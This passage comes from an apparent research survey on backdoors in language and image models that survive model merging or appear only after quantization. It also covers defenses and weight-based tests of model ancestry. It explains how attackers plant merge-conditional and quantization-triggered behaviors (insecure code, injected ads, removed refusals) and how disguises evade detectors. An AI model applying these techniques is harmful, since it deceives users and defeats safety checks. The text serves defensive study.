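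Useful skills survive the same scaling much better than the backdoor does, probably because the base model already had a good part of them. The base model averaged 59% accuracy on the six tasks before any fine-tuning, and the merge averaged 77%. The base model has no learned response to an arbitrary patch, so the backdoor depends entirely on the weight change.

Language models show the same effect. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a fine-tune of Llama-3-8B that made it answer every prompt containing a rare word with a fixed reply. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when they merged the model with two clean ones.

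Ordinary merging still does not reliably remove backdoors. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged two backdoored image models with four clean ones. They used a backdoor tailored to the models' architecture, and even with the most accurate merge method, attack success stayed above 70% on the two affected tasks. The trigger also caused more errors on the clean models' tasks.

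### Backdoors built to survive a merge

The BadMerging attack has two parts. The first is a trigger patch that exploits a weakness already in the base model, so it has some effect even if the attacker's model contributes nothing. The second is a planted weight change that increases this effect, and the attacker trains it to work at partial as well as full strength. Under task arithmetic, each part alone fooled the merged model on about 20% of images, and the two together fooled it on 98%.

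In Merge Hijacking, the attacker instead isolates a backdoor that works across several tasks, enlarges it to make up for the expected dilution, and then trains the model on an ordinary task so that it looks useful. The table compares both designs with ordinary backdoors in models merged by task arithmetic.

| Backdoor | Models in the merge | Attack success before merging | Attack success after merging |
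|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, image models | 6 | 100% | 5% |
| BadMerging, image models | 6 | 100% | 98% |
| Ordinary, language models | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Merge Hijacking, language models | 3 | 100% | 100% |

Merge Hijacking succeeded 92% to 97% of the time with three other merge methods. It kept working in merges of up to six models, and it needed a share of only about 0.2 in a merge of three.

A user who checked these models' accuracy would see little sign of an attack. The merge with BadMerging scored 76.4% on clean images, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge. The parent prepared for Merge Hijacking scored 80.8% on its advertised task, judging whether two sentences mean the same, which matched a clean fine-tune. After merging, the score was slightly lower with the prepared parent (74.4%) than with the clean one (77.8%).

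The attacker doesn't have to supply the model for the task that the backdoor affects. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attacker contributed a classifier for everyday objects, and another contributor supplied a clean one for traffic signs. The merged model classified 99% of traffic signs containing the trigger as stop signs. The attacker needed only the name of the target class and a few pictures of it.

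Adding more clean models to a merge weakens a backdoor, but an attacker can compensate. Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored image model with nine clean ones trained on the same task, which reduces the backdoor to a tenth of its size. An ordinary backdoor then worked less than 0.3% of the time, while the BadMerging backdoor worked 27% of the time on one dataset and 84% on another. Combining several versions of the BadMerging backdoor, and keeping only the weight changes whose direction all versions shared, raised success to 97% on the first dataset and above 99.9% on the second.

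They also found that BadMerging's triggers still have some effect in merges whose parents are all clean. Part of the danger therefore comes from the base model, as it does with jailbreaks that work across a whole family of merges. Inspecting the parents' weight changes would not reveal that part.

Merging several backdoored models does not reliably remove their backdoors. Pawlak and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arora and colleagues in which the backdoors sometimes canceled out. But when Yuan and colleagues merged two malicious models with different triggers and different planted replies, both attacks still worked.

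### Unsafe merges from parents that pass their tests

Hugging Face hosts over 160 merges derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, according to *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). People who make such merges may assume that models will be safe together if each passes a safety check. Two studies from 2026 show that an attacker can exploit this assumption.

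Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, prepare two parents. Let H be a weight change that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. For two parents, their design amounts to giving one model H + D and the other H − D, where D is a second change that keeps each model refusing. Averaging gives

½(H + D) + ½(H − D) = H

so the disguise cancels and the harm remains. The attack has no trigger, and the merged model is simply unsafe. Merges of the prepared parents gave harmful answers to 72% of harmful requests for Llama 2, 81% for Llama 3 and 85% for Mistral. For merges of the original parents, the figures were 2%, 3% and 24%.

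These rates are close to the worst case, because Li and colleagues searched for the merge settings that produced the highest rates. The attack also needs a victim who merges these two models in roughly equal shares. At shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula leaves H + 0.8D, so most of the disguise remains, and the rate of harmful answers from the Mistral merge fell to 47%.

The prepared parents do not always look normal either. The two Llama 2 parents complied with 26% and 29% of harmful requests, up from 3% and 8% before the attack, a rise that a basic safety test should catch. One Mistral parent dropped from 64% to 48% on a general knowledge test. Only some of the parents fit Li and colleagues' description of them as comparable to the originals.

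In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker needs to prepare only one parent model, without knowing which models it will be merged with or how. The attacker places the model's weights just inside the region where it refuses triggered requests, so that merging moves them out of that region. Chen and colleagues prove that such weights exist under certain assumptions, and that they must lie no farther from the region's edge than a merge can move them. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to put a model there by accident, so the attacker trains it against simulated merges, including the ones that would suppress the backdoor most.

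The table shows the share of 120 harmful requests that each model answered when Chen and colleagues merged two models by task arithmetic.

| Model family | Prepared parent alone, with trigger | Ordinary merge, with trigger | Merge with prepared parent, no trigger | Merge with prepared parent, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 7% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 87% |
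| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Merges of three models gave similar results, as did two other merge methods. These rates may not hold in larger merges, where each parent has a smaller share. Without the trigger, the Llama merge answered somewhat more plain harmful requests than ordinary merges, which answered only 2.5%. A careful tester might notice that difference, but the Qwen merge had no such difference to notice.

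### What merging does to safety training

Most merges involve no attacker, and the evidence on whether they keep their parents' safety training seems contradictory at first. The merges that Zhe and colleagues attacked with jailbreaks had refused every plain harmful request. But Li and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues that warns in its subtitle that *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*.

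The merging formula explains most of the difference. Safety training is also a weight change, and the outcome depends on which term of the formula contains it. Zhe and colleagues merged fine-tunes of chat models that already refused harmful requests, so the safety training was in W, the shared starting point, which merging does not scale down.

If the shared starting point is a raw pretrained model, each parent's safety training is in its own ΔW. Merging scales these changes down, but changes that produce the same behavior can reinforce one another. In Li and colleagues' study, the original Llama 2 parents complied with 3% and 8% of harmful requests, and their merge complied with 2%.

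The risk grows when only one parent has had safety training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged chat models with the base models they came from, so each merge contained only a fraction λ of the safety training. The merged models became more toxic as λ fell, though none was less safe than its base model. Scores for hazardous knowledge stayed about the same.

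Developers have good reasons to make such merges. Chat models tend to be overconfident, and mixing in the raw model corrects much of this. With λ at 0.7, a Llama-3.1-8B merge answered 33.0% of hard science questions correctly, compared with 29.1% for the chat model and 31.5% for the raw one. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 0.32 to 0.065. These scores don't show whether the merge made the model worse in other ways.

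A parent trained to comply with harmful requests is worse still, because its weight change works directly against the other parents' safety training. Hammoud and colleagues' "Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch" refers to this situation in its subtitle. It can happen without an attacker, since hobbyists also publish models with the refusals removed.

A merge can also keep one safety skill and lose another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to rate how harmful a request is and another to refuse jailbreaks. Merges of the two still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but their accuracy at rating harm was at most 12.9%. This probably happened because one fine-tune changed the weights much more than the other, so its changes dominated the merge. The result comes from a single pair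 of small models, but it shows that testing only refusals can miss a serious loss in another safety skill.

### Defenses and what they cost

Three defenses act on the merged model's weights. None requires the defender to know the trigger or which parent is malicious, but each reduces the model's accuracy somewhat.

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defense that can weaken an unknown backdoor in a merged model by subtracting a known one. The defender plants a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, in a spare model, computes the resulting weight change, and subtracts it from the merged model's weights. This can work because the two backdoors' weight changes overlap. The cosine similarity between the weight changes from the BadMerging attack and an ordinary backdoor was between 0.50 and 0.67.

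Yang and colleagues look for the dangerous weights instead. For each task, they compute a small disturbance to the images that imitates a trigger's effect. They then find the weight changes that respond most to it and reset those weights to the base model's values.

In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) separate the patterns in a model's internal activity that identify an image's content from those that aren't part of the content but can still change the model's answer. They then train a corrective model to resist the second kind and merge it with the suspect model.

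| Defense | What the defender needs | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, tested by Pawlak and colleagues | The base model and any dataset | 27% → 17% | 89.7% → 89.6% |
| Subtraction, tested by Zhu and colleagues | The same | 98% → 64% | 63.6% → 42.9% |
| Resetting suspect weights | Unlabeled test images for the tasks | Down 2 to 10 points | Down about 1 point |
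| Correcting internal activity | 10,000 general images | 98% → 0.5% | 63.6% → 58.7% |

The two tests of subtraction used different merges, ten models for one task and six models for six tasks, which may explain why the side effects differed so much. Subtraction also did little against the combined backdoors, lowering the attack success of one from 97% to 89% at best. Resetting weights takes little compute, but a 10-point reduction helps little when attack success starts above 70%.

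Correcting internal activity is clearly the most effective of the three against BadMerging. It also worked against an attacker who knew about it, cutting attack success from nearly 100% to 2.4%. Accuracy fell by 5 points on average but by more on some tasks, such as satellite images, where it dropped from 62% to 46%. Two older defenses did about as well against a backdoor that the attacker had planted with LoRA.

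All of these tests used image classifiers. For language models, Yuan and colleagues tried three general defenses against Merge Hijacking:

- Having another model rephrase every prompt cut attack success from 100% to about 40%, at a cost of up to 2 points in accuracy and an extra model call for each prompt.
- Comparing each word of the output with a clean reference model stopped the fixed reply completely, but accuracy on one task fell from 85% to 57%. When the backdoor flipped the answer instead of giving a fixed reply, the attack still worked about 70% of the time.
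- Fine-tuning the merge on 300 clean examples, with or without pruning, had no effect on the attack.

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to choose the merge coefficients using safety data. When Li and colleagues applied it to their two prepared parents, it gave nearly all the weight to one of them. Li and colleagues count this as a failure of the defense, but the result is close to a single prepared parent, which is much safer than the merge would have been. The user keeps most of the safety but loses the benefits of merging.

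### Why tests of the parents do not cover the merge

A safety test applies only to the weights that were tested. Merging produces new weights that depend on the other parents, the method and the coefficients, which the people who tested each parent can't know in advance. If the hobbyist changed the mix in Tamarack-Counsel from 50/50 to 70/30, test results for the 50/50 version would not automatically apply to the new one either.

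Chen and colleagues show how much this matters using BEAT, the detector that compares a model's responses to suspicious and known prompts. On their prepared parents, its AUC for telling triggered prompts from untriggered ones was between 0.50 and 0.57, little better than guessing. A hub that scanned the parents would have approved them. On the merges, the AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00, so merging created evidence that an existing tool could detect.

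Testing the parent models is still worthwhile, because an ordinary backdoor is at full strength there and easier to find than after merging dilutes it. Comparing a parent with the original model it came from would have exposed several of Li and colleagues' models. Tests of the merged model also have limits, since BEAT can detect a backdoor only if some of the prompts contain the trigger.

The law office can run such a detector on its own copy while it uses the model. It should not rely on any tests the hobbyist may have run on Tamarack-Counsel, because the office has a 4-bit copy, whose weights differ from the original's.

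## Quantized copies and behavior that appears only after quantization

The law office got its 4-bit file from someone who had no part in making Tamarack-Counsel, and most people who run models on their own computers probably get their files in a similar way. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, audited the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and noted that the party that quantizes a model is usually not the one that released it. *PRISM* (2026) lists GGUF sources for seven well-known models. Six are community accounts, such as `bartowski` and `mradermacher`, and one belongs to the model's developer.

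Quantized models received only 4% of the Hugging Face downloads that Longpre and colleagues traced, but many people get models through programs such as Ollama, which has its own library. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) puts downloads of k-quants, the GGUF formats with a K in their names, at over 100 million.

People use quantized copies made by others largely because it is convenient. To make a 4-bit copy, a user must first download the full-size model, and the better GGUF formats take a fair amount of computation to produce, so it makes sense for one volunteer to do the work once for everybody.

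A quantized copy can behave differently from its source because rounding or repackaging accidentally damaged it, or because someone prepared the source so that rounding would bring out a planted behavior.

### What rounding changes by accident

Quantizing a model to 4 bits or more usually causes only small accidental changes in its behavior. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as a baseline for their attacks in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*.

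| Precision | Score on general knowledge | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 62.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 8-bit | 62.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| 4-bit, FP4 | 59.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 60.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The 4-bit copies scored two or three points lower on general knowledge. Their rates for harmful requests rose in some cases and fell in others, and the largest difference from full precision was eight answers out of 520, so there is no sign that quantization weakened the refusals. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a systematic study that also found 4-bit quantization largely preserves trustworthiness, but warns that good task scores can hide the remaining risks.

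Refusals survive 4-bit quantization even though most of fine-tuning's changes are too small to alter a weight's 4-bit value. A weight that rises by 0.002 on a grid with steps of 0.013 has about a 15% chance (0.002 / 0.013) of crossing a rounding boundary, and if it does, its rounded value moves by a whole step. Averaged over many weights, the change is still 0.002, but with a lot of added noise, which also makes it harder to test whether two models are related.

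Small, narrow changes to a model are the most likely to be lost in the noise from quantization. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove information such as private data from a model, often aims for such changes to preserve the model's other abilities. A quantized copy may therefore retain more of that information than the full-precision model the developer tested, so developers who rely on unlearning should repeat their tests on the quantized versions.

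Below 4 bits, the damage can be severe. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested all 305 eligible files for programming-capable models in 15 model lines of Ollama's official library. Seven files solved at most 6 of 164 programming problems. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion weights, a group of 48 files in the library. The broken models ran without crashing. When asked for a function that returns the length of a text, one wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it does, but no working code.

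Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' original weights and got exactly the same numbers in every weight matrix, so the files were not corrupt. Most of them lacked calibration, in which the quantizer runs the model on sample text and records which weights matter most. It can then choose each block's scale to protect those weights. llama.cpp calls this record an importance matrix. With calibration, the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 106–113 problems, depending on the sample text, up from none. Two of the model's three 3-bit versions reached 76–89, while the third stayed weak. The library's 4-bit version solved 132.

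The same uncalibrated recipe left the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B working, so nobody could have predicted the failures from the recipe alone. An official label was not a reliable sign of quality either. Ollama's 2-bit file for the 3-billion-parameter model solved no problems, while a calibrated 2-bit file from `bartowski`, a community account, solved 104.

### What else a re-upload can change

A GGUF file can also contain a chat template, which tells the software how to mark the user's and the model's turns in a conversation. Patodiya found two versions of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from the account TheBloke that had no template, so Ollama used a generic format instead. The models kept generating extra conversation turns and solved 16 and 18 of the 164 problems. With the right template, the same weights solved 98 and 101.

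The file must also describe the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. In 2024 the developers of llama.cpp found that many older conversions lacked an entry specifying how to split text, and 26 of the 305 Ollama files still lacked it two years later. Twelve of these were versions of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, all of which performed badly, even at 16 bits. The other 14 worked, so the missing entry may not be the cause of the poor performance.

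If the original developer corrects a model's weights or chat template, existing quantized copies will not change unless their uploaders remake them, and a copy's name may not show that it is out of date.

File names and format codes can also mislead. One of the broken Ollama files was byte-for-byte identical to two Hugging Face uploads with unrelated names, and a third upload contained the same weights. A user who suspected the Ollama file and downloaded another to check it could have ended up with the same weights. Two files with the same format code can also differ. Liu and Tsai found that one publisher's Q4_K_M versions of Qwen3.5 models kept some matrices at higher precision than the standard Q4_K_M recipe does, though the model cards gave only the format code.

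### How one quantized model can have many originals

On a quantization grid with a step of 0.1, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both round to 0.3, as does any other weight between 0.25 and 0.35. Each weight in a model can move within a range like this without changing the quantized copy. Because a model can have billions of weights, a vast number of full-precision models share the same quantized form.

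Models that become identical when quantized can behave differently at full precision. For example, a model with two weights might refuse a harmful request when the weights add up to more than 0.65. If both weights are 0.34, the sum is 0.68 and the model refuses. Rounding to one decimal place makes both weights 0.3, so the sum falls to 0.6 and the model complies. A second model, with both weights at 0.26, complies before and after its weights are rounded to 0.3. Only the first model would pass a safety test at full precision, but their quantized copies are identical.

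*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models with the same quantized form can give different outputs at full precision, so a test at full precision does not certify the quantized model. Most effects of ordinary training carry over to the quantized copy because training lets weights cross the rounding boundaries. An attacker instead looks for a well-behaved model whose weights all round to the same values as those of a badly behaved one.

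### Attacks that quantization sets off

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that an attacker can plant behavior in a large language model that appears only after quantization. Earlier work had done this with small image classifiers. The attacker publishes a full-precision model on a hub and controls nothing after that. A user then quantizes the model with an ordinary, uncompromised tool, and this activates the planted behavior. The behavior needs no special phrase in the prompt, so it affects everyone who runs the quantized model.

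They planted three behaviors, each of which worked in three simple formats at once:

- StarCoder-3B, a programming model, wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests at full precision and 2.8% at 8 bits.
- Gemma-2B mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of its answers at full precision and up to 74.7% once quantized.
- Another version of Gemma-2B refused 0.7% of ordinary requests at full precision and up to 39.1% once quantized.

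Before the tampering, StarCoder-3B wrote secure code in only 70.5% of tests. A careful user who compared the original and tampered models at full precision would have chosen the tampered one.

The k-quants looked harder to attack because they search for the scale that gives each block the smallest error. That scale depends on all the weights in the block, so nobody can work out exactly how far each weight may move. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues found that a rough estimate is enough for an attack. They attacked three models, with 1.5, 3 and 8 billion weights, in nine k-quant formats. The table shows results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, with each behavior planted to appear in any of the nine formats. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last is in percentage points.

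| Planted behavior | Full precision | Lowest of nine formats | Highest of nine formats | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 55.6 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Content injection (mentions of McDonald's) | 0.9 | 23.9 | 85.9 | 85.0 |
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 1.6 | 21.1 | 31.7 | 30.1 |

Choosing a more precise format did not protect the user, since 69% of the code was still insecure at 6 bits, the most precise of the nine formats. The full-precision models scored within half a point of the original on general knowledge.

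Song and colleagues made the attack stronger in the simple formats. Their best results were 86.00% for refusing ordinary requests, 97.69% for answering harmful ones and 92.40% for inserting an advertisement. The 97.69% may be somewhat too high, because they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Their method also left more traces than the GGUF attack, as the full-precision versions of Llama-3.2-3B scored about three to four points lower than the original on general knowledge.

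Earlier work left open whether its method would work on more complex formats. *Widening the Gap*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports the first attack that works consistently on AWQ, GPTQ and the GGUF I-quants. The attack relies on outliers, which are weights far larger than their neighbors. In a 4-bit block whose other weights are no larger than 0.1, a single weight of 1.5 would increase the spacing between representable values from about 0.013 to about 0.2, and nearly all the other weights would round to zero. By choosing which blocks contain outliers, the attacker can predict how the quantized model will change.

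Some planted behaviors would be hard for a user to spot. Dardini and colleagues prepared models to translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision the models never confused friend and foe, but after quantization one swapped them in up to 85.02% of cases. The messages were artificial, which may have made the swap easier to learn. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the threat to agents, which can act on a mistake before anyone reads it.

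In all these attacks, the person who quantizes the model is honest. A dishonest one can tamper with the quantization itself. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* describes earlier attacks that plant a backdoor during quantization or use a compromised tool to change which way weights round. In *LLMQuA*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for integrity checks on the whole quantization process.

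If the maker of Tamarack-Chat had prepared it for such an attack, averaging it with Tamarack-Law would probably have spoiled the effect by moving weights out of their ranges. But Song and colleagues mention an earlier attack, Q-Misalign, designed to last through later fine-tuning, so an attacker might also find a way to make the effect survive a merge. The hobbyist would have had an easier task, because the fifth party quantized the merge itself.

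### Testing the file that will run

The most direct defense is to test the quantized model itself, as Egashira and colleagues recommended in 2024. Testing works better here than against an ordinary backdoor, because the tester doesn't have to guess a trigger. If a planted behavior appears in a quarter of all answers, 20 ordinary prompts have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of missing it.

The tester still has to recognize the behavior. A refusal with a plausible excuse may look like caution, and insecure code often runs without errors. The tampered Llama 3.1 solved 38.3% of the problems in a standard programming test in its Q4_K_M version, slightly more than the untampered model at full precision (37.9%). It would probably also pass Patodiya's quick test, which takes about 30 seconds per file and flagged all seven broken Ollama files. A better method is to give the same prompts to the full-precision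 and quantized models and look for differences that rounding alone would not explain, but this requires a machine that can run the full-precision model.

A clean test result applies only to the quantization format tested. Dardini and colleagues found that whether an attack carries over to another format depends on the rounding scheme and the model, and can't be predicted from the number of bits alone. Patodiya advises testing with the software and chat template that the user will run.

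### Quantizing the model oneself

Users who download the full-precision weights and quantize them themselves don't have to trust the uploader of a quantized copy, which protects them against a dishonest quantizer, a missing template or an outdated conversion. But if they skip calibration at 2 or 3 bits, they may produce the same kind of broken file that Patodiya found in Ollama's library.

Another option is to keep the downloaded copy, repeat the quantization and compare the results. Liu and Tsai checked 198 popular GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. All of them omitted details of the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type, which can change how a few weights round. Much of the missing information can be recovered. In a trial on eight files from four repositories, Liu and Tsai made exact copies of seven after supplying the missing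 settings.

An attacker can design full-precision weights that behave maliciously only after quantization, so a user who quantizes them correctly at home will still activate the attack. Repeating someone else's quantization will reproduce the malicious file exactly, so the file will appear sound. A digital signature on the source doesn't help either, because it proves who released the weights but doesn't show how they behave after quantization.

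### Disturbing the weights before rounding

If an attack depends on weights staying within their rounding ranges, a defender can push some weights out of range by adding a small random number to every weight before quantization. For example, 0.34 might become 0.36, which rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3. The quantized model then differs slightly from the one the attacker prepared.

The amount of noise matters. In the 2024 study, a tampered Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, wrote secure code in 18.5% of tests when quantized to 8 bits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 raised this to 32.6%, and 0.001 raised it to 97.5% without harming the model. At 0.01 the code was secure, but the model's programming score fell from 43.6 to 13.8. The best amount also varies by model. *Mind the Gap* found that 0.001 worked best for Qwen2.5-3B, while Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.0001 and got noticeably worse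 at 0.001. The researchers found these levels by measuring the attack at each one. Users can't do this if they don't know whether there is an attack.

Noise also fails against outliers, probably because one huge weight sets the quantization scale and noise barely changes it. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares noise with newer defenses, including two that also change the weights or the rounding. QVec, from *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), treats the shift that rounding causes as a task vector and counteracts it. QuantGuard changes whether individual weights round up or down.

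ReQOR corrects the quantized model with a low-rank adapter, without changing the quantized weights. It runs ordinary prompts through the model, measures where the output of each layer's matrices differs most from that of the full-precision matrices, and uses the adapter to correct those differences. The table shows, in percentages, attack success on Qwen2.5-3B with Song and colleagues' method for harmful requests, attack success with outliers on several models, and the general knowledge score of the defended Qwen model.

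| Defense | Song and colleagues' attack | Outlier attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |
| Random noise, 0.001 | 0.2 | 58.7 | 60.2 |
| QVec | 0.0 | 65.6 | 55.2 |
| QuantGuard | 0.2 | 69.4 | 61.1 |
| ReQOR, rank 32 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 62.4 |
| ReQOR, full | 0.0 | 0.3 | 63.7 |

ReQOR is the only one of these that stopped both attacks, and it also recovered some of the accuracy lost to rounding. The full version uses up much of the memory that quantization saved, raising the average size of the test models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, but the rank-32 version raises it only to 2.90 GiB. Seo and colleagues have not tested ReQOR against an attacker who knows about it and keeps the differences small on ordinary prompts. ReQOR also depends on the full-precision model behaving well, so it would restore any ordinary backdoor in that model.

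All four defenses start from the full-precision weights. The law office has only the 4-bit file, so it would first have to get the original merge from the hobbyist.

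## Testing from the weights whether two models are related

The law office can multiply its 4-bit values by their scales to get approximate weights, then compare these with Tamarack's public weights. The two sets will differ, so the office has to decide whether they differ less than the weights of two unrelated models would.

### The question as a hypothesis test

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from independent random weights. The test assumes that they did (the null hypothesis) and computes a p-value, the probability of finding at least as much similarity as was observed if that assumption is true.

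Two models are related only if they share initial weights, so shared training data or distillation alone does not make them related. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, add that models with the same initial weights are related even if neither descends from the other. By this definition, the Pythia variants that turned out to share their initial weights are related.

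A similarity score means little without a baseline. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that rejected the distance between weights as a test because some related pairs were farther apart than some independent ones. Comparing outputs is no more reliable. The first Llama is independent of Llama 2, yet its next-word predictions are closer to Llama 2's than those of Code Llama are, even though Code Llama is a fine-tune of Llama 2 for programming.

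### Shuffling the hidden units

The ideal baseline would be many new models trained exactly like the first one, each from new random weights. Training them would take far too much compute, but shuffling the first model's hidden units produces valid substitutes with almost none.

The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, which is why merging independent models fails. In many current language models, a feed-forward layer computes

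f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The gate matrix G and the up matrix U have one row for each hidden unit, and D has one column for each. The function σ acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies the two results unit by unit. If a matrix P reorders the rows of G and U, and the columns of D follow, the output stays the same because PᵀP cancels:

DPᵀ(σ(PGx) ⊙ PUx) = DPᵀP(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux) = f(x)

The initial weights are random, so every order of the units is equally likely at the start, and ordinary training treats all units alike. A shuffled copy of the finished model is therefore exactly as likely a result of training as the original. The test has four steps:

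1. Measure the similarity of the two models, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the first model at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the second step T times.
4. Rank the original similarity among all T + 1 values.

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

If the models are independent, the original order of the units is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled orders. If one is a fine-tune of the other, units in the same position still compute much the same thing, so shuffling them destroys the match.

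The p-value is valid whatever the second model is, so a developer who tests a suspected copy doesn't have to trust its maker. The test does require that the developer's own training treated all units alike, as standard methods do.

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, for ranking first out of 100. That threshold is too weak for searching a hub, since about 10 of every 1,000 unrelated models would reach it by chance. A p-value of one in a million would require 999,999 shuffles, each followed by a comparison of billions of weights.

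### Matching units instead

Zhu and colleagues avoid the shuffles by using a statistic whose distribution under the null hypothesis they can calculate. They compare every row of U in one model with every row of U in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. If the models are related, each row should pair with the row in the same position, whereas if they are independent, the pairing is random.

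Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order. For h units, where dᵢ is the difference between unit i's position and that of its partner:

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Suppose a layer has five units. If they pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 0.9. If they pair with 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, the squared differences add up to 22 and r is −0.1. A standard formula converts r into a p-value without shuffling. Real layers are so wide that even a weak correlation is decisive. With 14,336 units, as in each layer of Llama 3.1-8B, a correlation of 0.1 gives a p-value of about 10⁻³³.

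Each layer's units can be shuffled separately, so under the null hypothesis the layers give independent p-values, which Fisher's method combines into one. Another version of the test pairs units by their activity on random input instead of by their weights.

### Results on known and disputed models

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. Of the 210 pairs, 69 are related, and the matching test gave an extremely small p-value for each of those 69. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

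| Compared model | Related to Llama 2? | p-value from 99 shuffles | p-value from matching rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (first version) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The two versions of Vicuna show that a model's name is a poor guide to its ancestry. Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest related case because its makers started from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), equal to 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. Measuring the distance between weights, which the earlier work had rejected, also works when the shuffles are used as a baseline.

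The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B, again with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture, had a p-value of 0.57 against Llama 2. A tiny p-value shows that two models share ancestry, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third.

### Disguised and restructured models

Anyone who knows about the matching test can defeat it by fine-tuning a model and then shuffling its hidden units. Shuffling doesn't change the model's behavior, but it makes the pairing look random. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture.

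For these cases, Zhu and colleagues developed a paired-matrix test, which relies on G and U sharing their hidden units. The layer multiplies their outputs unit by unit, so anyone who moves a row of G must move the same row of U. The test runs text through both models, pairs the units once by their G outputs and once by their U outputs, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If the disguise moved unit 17 to position 4,000, both pairings should match unit 17 in the original with unit 4,000 in the copy. For independent models, the pairings should be unrelated.

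The paired-matrix test lacks the mathematical guarantee. Zhu and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no disguise can reorder G and U differently while preserving the output. They also cannot prove that the test's results are true p-values, though the results behave like them in practice. Results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while every related pair scored below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

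Two independent models might conceivably learn features so similar that both pairings agree. To check, the researchers trained two OLMo 7B models on the same data, in different orders and from different initial weights. At four points in training, the paired-matrix test gave values from 0.027 to 0.81. The other tests gave 12 more values, all above 0.05. One value as low as 0.027 among 16 is unremarkable. But these models had seen only 18 billion tokens by the end, so the 141 pairs of finished models are stronger evidence.

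The researchers also simulated a determined attacker. They replaced one feed-forward layer of Vicuna 1.5 with a randomly initialized one twice as wide, and trained it to imitate the old layer's outputs. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and every replacement still matched the corresponding layer of Llama 2. The new layers started from random weights, so the test can detect more than inherited weights. A match in a single layer could also come from close imitation of that layer.

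The paired-matrix test can also compare individual layers. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared all 32 layers of the larger model with all 28 of the smaller one and identified which layers Meta had probably kept. With 896 comparisons and a cutoff of 0.0001, chance would produce about 0.09 false matches. In the first layer, the 8,192 remaining units were spread throughout the original 14,336.

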